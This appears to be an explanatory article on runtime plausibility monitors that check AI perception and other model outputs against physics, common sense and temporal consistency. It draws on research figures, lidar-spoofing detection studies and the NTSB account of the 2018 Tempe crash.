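# Plausibility monitors: checking AI outputs against knowledge of the world at runtime

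## What a plausibility monitor is and what an alarm shows

A plausibility monitor is a program that runs beside an AI model and checks its outputs against something people already know about the world. This knowledge can come from physics, common sense, logic or a written rule. For example, a car does not vanish for a thirtieth of a second, a mailbox does not cross the road, and nobody graduates before being born. The monitor raises an alarm when an output conflicts with this knowledge. The model being checked, called the monitored model, may be an object detector in a car, a program that classifies heart rhythms, a language model, or an agent that runs on one.

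Plausibility monitors are needed because of the way AI models fail. An ordinary program that goes wrong often crashes or prints an error message. Machine-learning systems fail silently, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. They keep returning answers, and some of the answers are wrong. The correct answers are also unavailable while the model is running. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with ordinary software monitoring, where engineers can measure the system's state and check it against a requirement. A car has no such measurement of whether a pedestrian is there, because finding out is the detector's job. A monitor therefore has to find errors indirectly. It can compare the output with a second sensor, with domain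 knowledge such as Newton's laws, or with the model's own outputs a moment earlier.

### The parts of a monitor

Suppose someone asks a language model what year a woman born in 1950 graduated from university, and the model answers 1940. A monitor reads the model's input (the question, which includes the birth year) and its output. Its knowledge is that people are born before they graduate. The constraint expresses this in a form a program can test, by requiring the graduation year to be later than the birth year. The monitor compares the two years and reaches a verdict, here that the output violates the constraint. The verdict triggers a response, which might be to log the event, correct the answer, make the system abstain, block the answer or stop the system.

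A check can return a severity score instead of a plain yes or no. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) uses such scores, for instance the number of objects that one sensor detects and another does not, with zero meaning that the check has nothing to report. The response to an alarm depends on what is at stake. Kang and colleagues mention responses ranging from logging to shutting down an autopilot. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) adds the option of handing control to a human operator or to a less capable but safer system.

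In a machine that moves, the response also has a deadline. Under the robot framework in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), designers should state for each monitored condition which signal the monitor reads and how often, what threshold counts as a violation, what must happen then and by when, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose camera system processes ten frames a second. At 72 kilometres an hour the car travels two metres per frame, so if its monitor needs five frames to notice that a pedestrian is missing from the system's output, the car loses ten metres of braking distance.

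A plausibility monitor is separate from the model it checks. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) distinguish such external monitors from internal ones, where developers train the model to predict its own failures. They see an advantage in separation because safety engineers can build and change the monitor without retraining the model, and a separate team may not repeat the model developers' mistakes.

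### From program assertions to logical scaffolds

The idea is much older than the models. Programmers have long written assertions into their code, which are statements that should be true whenever the program reaches a certain line, such as "the amount of this transfer is greater than zero". The computer tests the statement each time and reports any failure. Kang and colleagues trace the practice to papers from 1947 and 1949, the second by Alan Turing.

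Versions for AI systems began to appear in 2018. Gilpin (2018), in *Reasonableness Monitors*, proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbouring parts do, and that a failure to find an explanation is evidence of a fault. In the same year, Kang and colleagues presented a first version of model assertions, short functions that test a model's inputs and outputs, and they published the full account in 2020. Aréchiga, DeCastro and colleagues (2019), in *Better AI through Logical Scaffolding*, proposed a more general notion that treated the two earlier proposals as special cases for perception systems. They wanted the same kind of check for programs that predict what pedestrians and drivers will do next. Their paper is a short proposal without experiments, but it states more clearly than the others what such a check can establish.

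Aréchiga and colleagues start from the premise that AI programs lack a specification. A complete specification would define the right outputs for every input. Nobody can write one for recognising pedestrians, so developers use a test set, a collection of examples with known answers, and aim for a good score on it. A logical scaffold is much more limited than a specification. It is a single statement that people believe to be true of the relation between the program's inputs and outputs, and it would follow from a complete specification if one existed. Aréchiga and colleagues conclude that satisfying a scaffold is necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient.

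In symbols, let S(x, y) mean that y is a right output for input x, and let C(x, y) mean that the pair satisfies the constraint. The constraint follows from correctness:

S(x, y) ⇒ C(x, y)

This is equivalent to

not C(x, y) ⇒ not S(x, y)

so an output that violates the constraint is wrong. The reverse implication, from C(x, y) to S(x, y), does not hold, and an output that satisfies the constraint may be right or wrong.

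If the woman born in 1950 graduated in 1972, the monitor catches the answer 1940 because it violates the constraint. It passes 1973, which is also wrong, because that year is later than 1950. A stricter constraint catches more errors but still misses many. If it requires that she was at least ten years old when she graduated and that the year is no later than 2026, the 67 years from 1960 to 2026 all pass, and 66 of them are wrong.

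If the constraint is tightened further, so that the monitor accepts only graduates aged 18 to 30, thirteen years pass, from 1968 to 1980. Twelve of them are wrong, still including 1973. But some people do graduate at 45, so a correct answer no longer has to satisfy the constraint, and the monitor will sometimes reject one. Whoever writes a constraint has to decide how strict to make it, since one that is always true catches little, and one that catches more is only usually true.

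### What follows from a violation

If the monitor has read the input and output correctly and the constraint holds in the case at hand, a violation means that the output is wrong. An alarm therefore has three possible explanations: the output is wrong, the monitor's own input is wrong, or the constraint has an exception.

The designer hopes for the first. Even then, the alarm may not show which output is wrong. Kang and colleagues describe a check that compares the objects found by a car's camera with those found by its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A disagreement between the two shows that at least one of them has made an error, but not which one.

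Errors in the monitor's own input are easy to overlook. If the birth year in the question is a typo for 1915, then 1940 may be right, but the monitor will still raise an alarm. More generally, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical events into the symbols that the monitor reads. Kang and colleagues give an idea of how often this translation fails. One of their checks raised an alarm when an object appeared in street video for an implausibly short time. The monitor first had to match the boxes that belonged to the same object in successive frames. The researchers examined 50 alarms by hand and found that 44 came from detector errors and six from the monitor's own matching of boxes.

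Most common-sense knowledge has exceptions. For example, a mailbox can cross the road on the back of a truck. Aréchiga and colleagues include an exception in one of their examples, the expectation that drivers and pedestrians avoid harm to themselves unless they are out of control. A constraint can also stop being true because the world has changed. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues expects about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive. A practitioner there said that if the share jumped to 20%, something would be wrong with either the model or the population. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods that build domain knowledge into a model seem to produce more false alarms than other methods, and exceptions may be part of the reason.

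The response to an alarm should depend on which of the three explanations is likely. A log entry does little harm if the monitor was wrong. Automatic correction is riskier, because in the second and third cases it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. An emergency stop on a motorway can cause the kind of accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

### Why the absence of an alarm proves little

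This is largely because wrong answers can satisfy a constraint, as the 66 wrong years do. Adding constraints rules out more wrong answers, but passing them all guarantees a right answer only if together they form a complete specification. In practice, teams are far from having one. Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who run machine-learning systems. Teams in only two of the seven groups wrote their domain knowledge down as formal checks, such as that a customer's age lies between 0 and 120, and the researchers judge it infeasible to cover every case. In five of the seven, much of the knowledge was unwritten, and a team might learn of an error from an angry phone call.

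A monitor can also fail to raise an alarm because it is broken. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, wrong thresholds and interrupted service among the ways monitors fail, and says designers should specify what the system does when that happens. Without such a provision, an outside observer can't tell whether the monitor has failed or the constraint is satisfied.

### Three neighbouring methods

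Other methods also try to flag bad outputs, and they draw on different evidence.

A confidence score, the number a model attaches to its own output, is easy to obtain but often misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. A network named a digit with a probability of 0.95 or more for around 4,000 of them. A plausibility monitor can catch such confident errors because it ignores the score. Kang and colleagues' checks found mistakes at the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence. But a plausibility monitor is not always better than a confidence score. A check that the output is a digit from 0 to 9 would accept the network's answer for every clothing picture.

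Detectors of unfamiliar inputs raise an alarm when a model's input differs from its training data. The assumption is that models do well on familiar inputs and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no others. The researchers ran 18 tests on mixtures of familiar images and images of things outside the model's categories. In at least half of them, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were corrupted or were deliberate attacks. Models can also do well on unfamiliar images. When the researchers moderately brightened a set of pictures, the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so an alarm on every brightened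 picture would have been false for 80% of them.

Fact-checking looks up the answer. A fact-checker with access to the university's records can find 1972 and reject 1973, which no constraint on birth years can do. Fact-checking is the stronger method when a reliable record exists. A plausibility monitor is for cases where there is no record or no time to consult one, but it passes every plausible error.

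### Precision, recall and the false-alarm rate

To judge a monitor, one needs to know which outputs were wrong and which set off an alarm. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for a model that locates the runway in images of an aircraft's approach. They tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images and counted its output as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or marked one where there was none. The monitor in the table compares the model's internal values with those from correct detections in training. It is not a plausibility monitor, but the arithmetic is the same for any monitor. The counts are per 1,000 images.

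| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 40 | 162 | 202 |
| Model right | 66 | 732 | 798 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that point to an error (40 of 106, or 38%). Recall is the share of errors that trigger an alarm (40 of 202, or 20%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that trigger an alarm (66 of 798, or 8%). Most of the alarms are false even though this rate is low, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by about four to one.

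The column without alarms shows that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that an image is correct. Of all the images, 20.2% are wrong, compared with 18.1% (162 of 894) of those the monitor passes.

Adding monitors raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Dario and colleagues combined this monitor with a check on the aircraft's position and a check for unusual-looking images, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Recall rose to 48%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 39% and precision fell to 24%.

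Published results for plausibility monitors often give only precision, the first of the three measures. Kang and colleagues report a precision of 88% to 100% for their checks, based on 50 alarms for each. These figures are high, but a monitor that raises very few alarms, all of them correct, has a precision of 100% even if it misses nearly every error. Recall is harder to measure because a missed error leaves no alarm to examine.

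## Checking that detected objects behave steadily over time

A car in one frame of a video is almost certainly still there, and still a car, in the next. A monitor can therefore compare the detector's current output with its output from a moment earlier, without a second sensor or the correct answer. This is a consistency check, which compares several outputs with one another.

Object detectors often break this constraint. A detector returns a list of boxes for an image, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Many detectors process each frame separately, and Kang and colleagues note that video systems often use detectors trained on still photographs. The score can drop below the threshold for a frame or two when a lamp post partly covers a car, the light changes, or motion blurs the picture. The box then disappears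 although the car is still visible. *Albireo* (2026), a design for video detection on low-power devices, lists these causes and calls the result detector flicker.

### Linking boxes from frame to frame

A box doesn't identify the individual object it surrounds, so the monitor must first match boxes that belong to the same object. It usually does this by measuring how much two boxes overlap, as a share of the total area they cover together.

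Suppose a traffic camera records 25 frames a second. In the first frame, the detector puts a box around a car, from pixel 200 to pixel 300 across the image. In the second frame it returns no box. In the third it returns a box of the same height from pixel 212 to pixel 312. The boxes together span 112 pixels and share 88 of them, an overlap of 79%. If the monitor links boxes that overlap by more than half, and looks back more than one frame, it gives both boxes the same identifier. It then has a record of one object that was present, absent and present again within 0.08 seconds.

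If the monitor looked back only one frame, the third box would get a new identifier. The record would then show one car vanishing and another appearing, instead of one car flickering.

Once the boxes have identifiers, the monitor can check whether an object vanishes and returns too quickly (flicker), appears for an implausibly short time, or changes class.

### The model-assertion interface

Kang and colleagues wrote their model assertions as Python functions that take a list of recent inputs and outputs. For flicker, the severity score could be the number of objects that flickered. Their method uses the score only to rank alarms, so it does not have to be a probability.

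Their example of a hand-written assertion is the comparison of camera and lidar mentioned earlier. Software first projects the lidar's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image. The function then adds 1 to the score for each lidar box that no camera box overlaps. If the lidar model finds three vehicles and the camera model finds only two of them, the score is 1. A vehicle that the camera model finds and the lidar model misses adds nothing.

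Steadiness checks are simpler to specify, because Kang and colleagues' library generates them from three things that the developer supplies:

- An identity function returns an identifier for each output, such as the number that links a car's boxes.
- An attributes function returns the properties that should stay the same for that identifier, such as the class.
- A time threshold, T, sets the shortest time for which an object may plausibly appear or disappear.

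By default, the library allows one transition, meaning one appearance or disappearance, in any window of T seconds. If T is one second, the car in the example triggers an alarm because it disappears in the second frame and reappears in the third, making two transitions 0.04 seconds apart. A car that drives out of view doesn't trigger an alarm because it makes only one transition. Neither does a car that spends three seconds behind a lorry, because its two transitions are too far apart to fall in the same window.

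The library can also propose a correction. If an object's class changes, the library substitutes the class the object had most often. For a missing box, the developer supplies a rule, such as averaging the positions in the neighbouring frames, which here gives a box from pixel 206 to pixel 306. The monitor can't calculate this average until the third frame arrives, so the correction suits stored video and training data better than a vehicle that has to act on the second frame.

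A live system has to fill a gap in detections before it knows whether the object will return. *Albireo* does this by carrying a lost object forward for at most two frames, and only if the detector's recent confidence in it was high. In pilot tests, carrying objects forward for five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output.

### Tests on four kinds of data

Kang and colleagues tested six assertions on television news, traffic video, driving data and heart recordings. For each assertion, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

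| Data | Constraint | Alarms that pointed to a model error | Lines of code (with helper functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV news | A face that stays in place during a scene keeps its identity, gender and hair colour | 50 of 50 | 7 (39) |
| Heart recordings | The diagnosis does not change and change back within 30 seconds | 50 of 50 | 23 (50) |
| Traffic video | A vehicle does not vanish and quickly return | 48 of 50 | 18 (60) |
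| Traffic video | A vehicle does not appear only briefly | 44 of 50 | 18 (35) |
| Traffic video and driving data | Three vehicles do not overlap heavily | 50 of 50 | 14 (28) |
| Driving data | Lidar and camera models find the same vehicles | 49 of 50 | 11 (28) |

These counts give the precision of 88% to 100% mentioned earlier, and no check needed more than 60 lines of code. A sample of 50 leaves some uncertainty, since an assertion with a true precision of 94% would have about a one in twenty chance of scoring 50 out of 50. The news footage was also a favourable test, because the research lab that supplied the 50 hour-long segments already knew they were problematic.

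The heart check has an unusually firm basis in European guidelines, which require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. A diagnosis that appears and disappears in less than 30 seconds therefore conflicts with the guidelines.

The researchers could not use the flicker check on the driving data because it has only two samples a second. A car moving at 72 kilometres an hour covers ten metres between samples, so its boxes in consecutive samples may not overlap. The detector could also lose and recover the car many times between samples, and the data would not show it.

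The previous section mentioned that some errors ranked at the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence. That figure comes from the traffic video, where Kang and colleagues took the ten most confident errors that each assertion caught. A missing box has no confidence score, so for flicker they averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap. These cases show that a detector can detect a car with high confidence in one frame and miss it in the next.

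These tests did not measure recall.

### Retraining on the alarms

Examples that trigger an alarm could also be used to train the model. Kang and colleagues first tried retraining on the automatic corrections, without human labels. For the traffic detector, they used 1,000 extra frames, of which 750 had triggered the flicker check and 250 were random.

They measured the result by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors that runs from 0 to 100. The calculation goes through the detector's boxes from most to least confident and counts a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled object closely enough. At each box, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes. A detector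 gets a high score if it finds most of the objects and ranks few false boxes above them.

The traffic detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9. On the driving data, where the researchers used lidar detections to add boxes the camera model had missed, the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1. The heart classifier's accuracy rose less, from 70.7% to 72.1%.

A second experiment used the alarms to choose which frames people should label. The method first samples evenly across the assertions. After each round of labelling and retraining, it measures how much each assertion's alarm count has fallen and takes more frames from the assertions whose counts fell most. It still samples a quarter of the frames evenly so that no assertion is left out. On the traffic video, this method reached 62 mAP with 40% fewer labels than selecting frames at random or selecting those on which the detector was least confident.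 By the fifth round, it scored 1.5 points higher than either alternative. On the heart recordings, where only one assertion was available, it did about as well as selecting by low confidence.

A model with fewer alarms is not necessarily more accurate, although the selection method assumes it is. A detector that misses the car in all three frames of the earlier example triggers no flicker alarm, yet it is worse than one that misses the car once. Fewer alarms would therefore not have been enough to show improvement, and the evidence for it is the accuracy on separate test data.

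### Writing the constraints in temporal logic

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints about time are awkward to express in their interface. Temporal logic is a formal language for expressing them, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "in the previous frame". Engineers have long used it to check signals such as speed or pressure. Video is harder to check because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets a formula refer to every object in a frame, its class and confidence, and the time the detector reported it.

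Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks such formulas while a system is running. One of their constraints requires consistent detections. In simplified notation, with P for confidence, it is:

for all a: (P(a) > 0.8 and a is away from the image edges) ⇒ previously, there exists b: (b = a and P(b) > 0.7)

In words, this means that if the detector's confidence in any object in the current frame is above 0.8 and the object is not near the edge of the image, then the same object was in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents false alarms from objects that are just entering or leaving the image.

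For the car that vanished for one frame, the formula raises no alarm in the second frame, because there is no box to check. It raises one in the third frame, when the car is back and the monitor finds that it was missing from the frame before. If the detector never finds the car again, there is no alarm.

A constraint written in formal notation can still be wrong. Balakrishnan and colleagues' second formula is meant to require that an object's box overlaps its previous box by at least 30%. As printed, it requires only that the previous frame contain some object for which, if it is the same object, the boxes overlap by that much. Any different object meets this condition because the "if" part is false for it. The formula can therefore hold even when a car has jumped across the image, as long as the previous frame contained another object. Requiring both that the object is the same and that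 the boxes overlap would fix the formula.

The researchers ran both formulas in a driving simulator, on scenes such as a cyclist crossing a badly lit road. With ten objects in view, each check took about half a millisecond per frame. They did not report how many detection errors the formulas caught.

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic extends the language to areas and positions, so that a formula can forbid an object from jumping across the image. It comes from Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. One of their constraints is that a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. They tested it on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving video, after assigning identifiers to the detector's boxes by hand. The detector's output for object 2 was:

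| Frame | Class | Left and right edges of the box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 479 to 690 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 493 to 699 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 511 to 724 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 493 to 705 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 551 to 658 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 506 to 695 |

In frame 2, the class changes although the box has hardly moved and has kept its size. The constraint is meant to catch this kind of error. In frame 4, the box is half as wide as before and closely matches a pedestrian box that had identifier 3 one frame earlier. The detector had lost the cyclist, and the identifier had passed to the neighbouring box. Both changes violate the constraint, but replacing the class with the most common one would correct the first and mislabel a pedestrian as a cyclist in the second.

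Hekmatnejad and colleagues state that their simpler formulas assume that the detector always detects objects and that every object has a unique identifier. Where identifiers are unreliable, a formula can compare overlapping boxes instead, but it is then longer and slower to check. There is no comparable workaround when the detector misses an object.

### Fake objects in laser-scanner data

An object that suddenly appears may be a sign of an attack. A lidar builds its picture of the road by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can add points to that picture by sending false pulses. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) considers an attacker who uses up to 200 such points to create a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist a few metres ahead of a vehicle, which might brake hard to avoid it.

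Their check, called 3D-TC2, uses a neural network to predict from 20 earlier scans what each cell of a grid, a map of the road from above, will contain now. For each detected box, the monitor finds the most common prediction among the cells inside and raises an alarm if it differs from the detector's class. A fake car is absent from the earlier scans, so the network should predict mostly background in the cells beneath it.

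The researchers inserted fake objects into 362 frames of driving data and tested two detectors. The check caught 98% to 99% of the fake cars that fooled a detector, but only 57% of fake pedestrians with one detector and 47% with the other. For fake cyclists, the figures were 95% and 46%. You and colleagues attribute the weak results to the prediction network, which classifies pedestrians correctly about 77% of the time and cyclists about 19%. All of these are recall figures, which the researchers could calculate because they had planted the errors and knew how many there were.

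3D-TC2 catches 98% of fake cars, but its false alarms make that less impressive. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) retested it in *ADoPT* and found that it flagged about 20% of frames that contained no attack. At ten frames a second, this would mean about two false alarms every second.

Cho and colleagues' alternative uses the lidar points instead of the detector's boxes. It moves the points from ten earlier scans to where they should be now, adds the new scan, and groups nearby points into clusters. It then deletes every cluster that contains an old point, leaving those that contain only points from the new scan. In tests, this check caught 95% to 98% of the same fake objects, including pedestrians, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. But it took 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 72 kilometres an hour travels 42 metres. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy.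 The check also tends to fail when the false points touch a real object, because they then join its cluster.

In both studies, each fake object appeared in a single frame. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the monitor and designs the attack to pass its checks, could keep the fake object in place across frames and so give it a history. Cho and colleagues suggest preventing this by removing the false points as soon as the monitor finds them, but they did not test the idea.

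### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers often cite the crash as a reason for steadiness checks. Hekmatnejad and colleagues, for example, write that the car could not predict the woman's path because its software did not classify her consistently. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records the software's output in detail.

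| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
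| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new object, and usually as a stationary one, even though she was walking steadily.

The first classification came from radar, and the software treated the lidar's detection 5.2 seconds before impact as a new object. A steadiness check using the software's own tracking would therefore have counted the first change of classification at 4.2 seconds and the second at about 3.8. If it allowed only one change per second, it would have raised an alarm at the second change, when the car was a little over 70 metres from the point of impact. Within the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, the car would have needed about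 42 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour.

It is much less clear how the car would have responded to the alarm. An unstable classification does not show that a person is in the road or that anything is about to enter the car's path. Uber was already so concerned about false alarms that its software delayed braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency. It seems very unlikely that the company would have let an unstable label trigger the brakes. A warning sound for the safety operator is more realistic. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

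A steady classification might not have saved the woman either. The software was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it kept the same class for more than a moment, as it did at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. If it had classified her as a vehicle throughout, a check for class changes would have found nothing wrong.

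After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When the company then simulated the crash with a newer version, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. Because the new version differed in several ways, the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. But keeping the history deals with the problem directly, while a monitor could only have reported it.

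### Steady errors and sudden events

Comparing a model's outputs over time does not reveal consistent errors, which the model makes the same way each time. For example, a detector might label a mobility scooter as a motorcycle in every frame. Checks that compare an object's class with its motion, described in the next section, might catch this error.

The most dangerous consistent error is an object that the detector never finds. It has no box, and so no identifier or history to examine. You et al. expect their check to detect an attack that suddenly hides an object the detector had been reporting. They expect it to fail if the object was hidden from the start, for instance because the attacker placed a specially designed object on the road before the car approached.

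Low frame rates make it harder to distinguish steady objects from unsteady ones. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose checking the frame rate by requiring that each car's boxes overlap for at least three frames and by at least 10% of their area. If they do not, the frame rate may be too low for the other constraints to be meaningful.

Real events can also look like errors. A child who runs out from between two parked cars appears suddenly in the middle of the image, which violates the constraint in *PerceMon* that a confidently detected object was also there one frame earlier. The alarm is false because the detector is right. This does little harm if the system only logs the alarm, but it could be fatal if the system ignores objects until it has detected them steadily.

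Some systems do wait in this way, and it works well for slower hazards. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes cameras that report a fire only after detecting it in several consecutive frames. Single frames had produced many false reports because the detector mistook clouds, steam and grey surfaces for fire. Waiting was the main reason the false-alarm figure for fire fell from 52% to 4%. A delay of a few frames is acceptable for a fire alarm but can be dangerous in a car because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, even full braking may then come too late to avoid a collision.

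*TRIM* (2026) tested monitors that follow the internal values of a three-dimensional object detector over time, but do not check whether its outputs are steady. The best version had a false-alarm rate of 24% when it caught half of the errors (50% recall), 64% at 90% recall, and 76% at 95% recall. At 80% recall, the false-alarm rate was 50.2% with earlier frames and 53.5% for a matching monitor that used only the current frame.

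## Checking detections against physics and a second sensor

A detection can be steady from frame to frame and still be physically impossible. Suppose a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and its detector puts a box 85 pixels high around something it labels a person. The box alone doesn't give the object's height, because distant objects look smaller. With a distance from the car's laser scanner, a monitor can calculate it:

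real height = box height × distance ÷ focal length

At 20 metres, the object is 85 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 1.7 metres tall, which fits a person. If the scanner measures 60 metres, the object would be 5.1 metres tall, which is too tall for a person, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The alarm doesn't show whether the class or the distance is wrong. The detector may have labelled a figure on a billboard as a person, or the monitor may have used the wrong laser points. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that an outline in an image has no depth, so the laser points inside it can come from something in front of the object or from the background. If a person stands 20 metres away and the monitor uses points from a wall at 60 metres, it raises a false alarm about a correct detection. The paper's system separates the points by distance before using them.

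People also differ in height, so the monitor has to accept a range. If it allows heights from 1 to 2.1 metres, an 85-pixel box is plausible at any distance from about 12 to 25 metres. The check then catches a wrong estimate of 60 metres but misses one of 24 metres. It also can't distinguish a person from a car without using the width of the box, since the typical car in the same paper is 1.73 metres high.

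If the camera has a fixed view, a monitor can work without the laser scanner. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that learns from data the usual size of boxes at each place in the image. On a flat road, an object's place in the image is a rough guide to its distance.

### Limits on position, size and speed

Systems that combine several sensors can apply many such limits at once. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a monitor for roadside sensors that extend the view of automated cars. The monitor checks that each reported object is close to a mapped road and within set limits, including 25 metres for length, 5 metres for height and 80 metres per second for speed. It also checks whether the object was in the sensor's field of view and not hidden behind other objects.

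The further an object exceeds a limit, the more credibility it loses. An object 3.5 metres (one lane width) off the road keeps 37% of the credibility it would have on the road, and one 7 metres off keeps 14%. This gradual loss allows for small measurement errors.

The monitor divides its belief about each object among three possibilities: the object exists, it doesn't exist, or its existence is unknown. If a sensor reports a truck 40 metres long, the monitor treats the report as evidence that the truck doesn't exist. If a sensor reports something far outside its field of view, the monitor shifts its belief to "unknown", because a sensor that could not have detected the object provides no evidence either way. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) applies a similar check to cars that share detections with one another. If a car reports an object that it could not have detected from its estimated position,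 the object's position, the car's position or both are untrustworthy.

Limits on single quantities have to be loose. The speed limit of 80 metres per second (288 kilometres an hour) must allow for fast cars, so it also allows a pedestrian moving at 200 kilometres an hour. Geissler and colleagues therefore added a rule that combines size and speed, flagging as implausible any object less than 2 metres long and wide that moves faster than 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). This catches the pedestrian at 200 kilometres an hour but passes one at 60.

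Physical limits alone may catch only a minority of errors, even when they rarely raise a false alarm. *I See You* (2026) gives figures for a group of robots that work out their relative positions by matching their lidar scans. Two checks are meant to catch wrong matches. One flags a match that puts two robots in the same space. The other flags a match if one robot has a clear view of the place where another should be but its laser hits nothing there.

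The rule against overlapping bodies rejected 64 of 536 wrong estimates, and the visibility rule rejected another 136. Together they caught 37% of the errors and rejected only 7 of 1,145 correct estimates, for a precision of 97%. The other errors passed because a wrong position is usually still possible.

### Predicting what a radar should measure

A more demanding check predicts what the sensor should have measured if the detection is correct, then compares this with the actual measurement. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) presents such a check for a neural network that locates vehicles just before a possible crash. It focuses mainly on the vehicle's heading, the direction it points, because a wrong heading leads to a wrong prediction of its path.

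The monitor uses the network's estimate of the vehicle's position, size and heading to calculate which sides face the radar. It then divides the vehicle's edges into 10 by 10 centimetre cells and predicts how many reflections each cell should return and how strong they should be. Nearer cells return more reflections. The wheels also return more, because different parts of a turning tyre move at different speeds and the radar registers them separately.

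To compare the predicted pattern with the measured one, Engert and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It treats each pattern as a row of piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. Take four neighbouring cells along the side of a car:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
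| Predicted share of reflections | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Measured share of reflections | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The two rows match if 20% of the reflections move from cell 1 to cell 4, a distance of 30 centimetres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 × 30 = 6 centimetres. If those reflections had to move only to cell 2, it would be 2 centimetres. Comparing the rows cell by cell would treat the two cases as equally bad, although a pattern that is off by one cell is a better match than one that is off by three.

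The monitor calculates this distance for three features of the reflections: their position, number and strength. It repeats the calculation with the vehicle turned by up to 10 degrees either way, in one-degree steps, and adopts the heading with the lowest total. In one example frame, this heading differed from the network's by 6 degrees.

On 1,192 real radar frames, the average heading error fell by 19%, from 3.50 to 2.84 degrees. The share of frames with an error of 5 degrees or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. The monitor could not fully correct some large errors, because it can turn the vehicle by only 10 degrees and one frame in twenty had an original error of more than 11.

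The monitor also changes headings that are already right. When the researchers gave it the true position and heading in 7,324 other frames, it changed the heading by an average of 3.35 degrees. The network's median heading error in the main test was only 2.24 degrees. The corrections helped overall, but they probably made some good headings worse.

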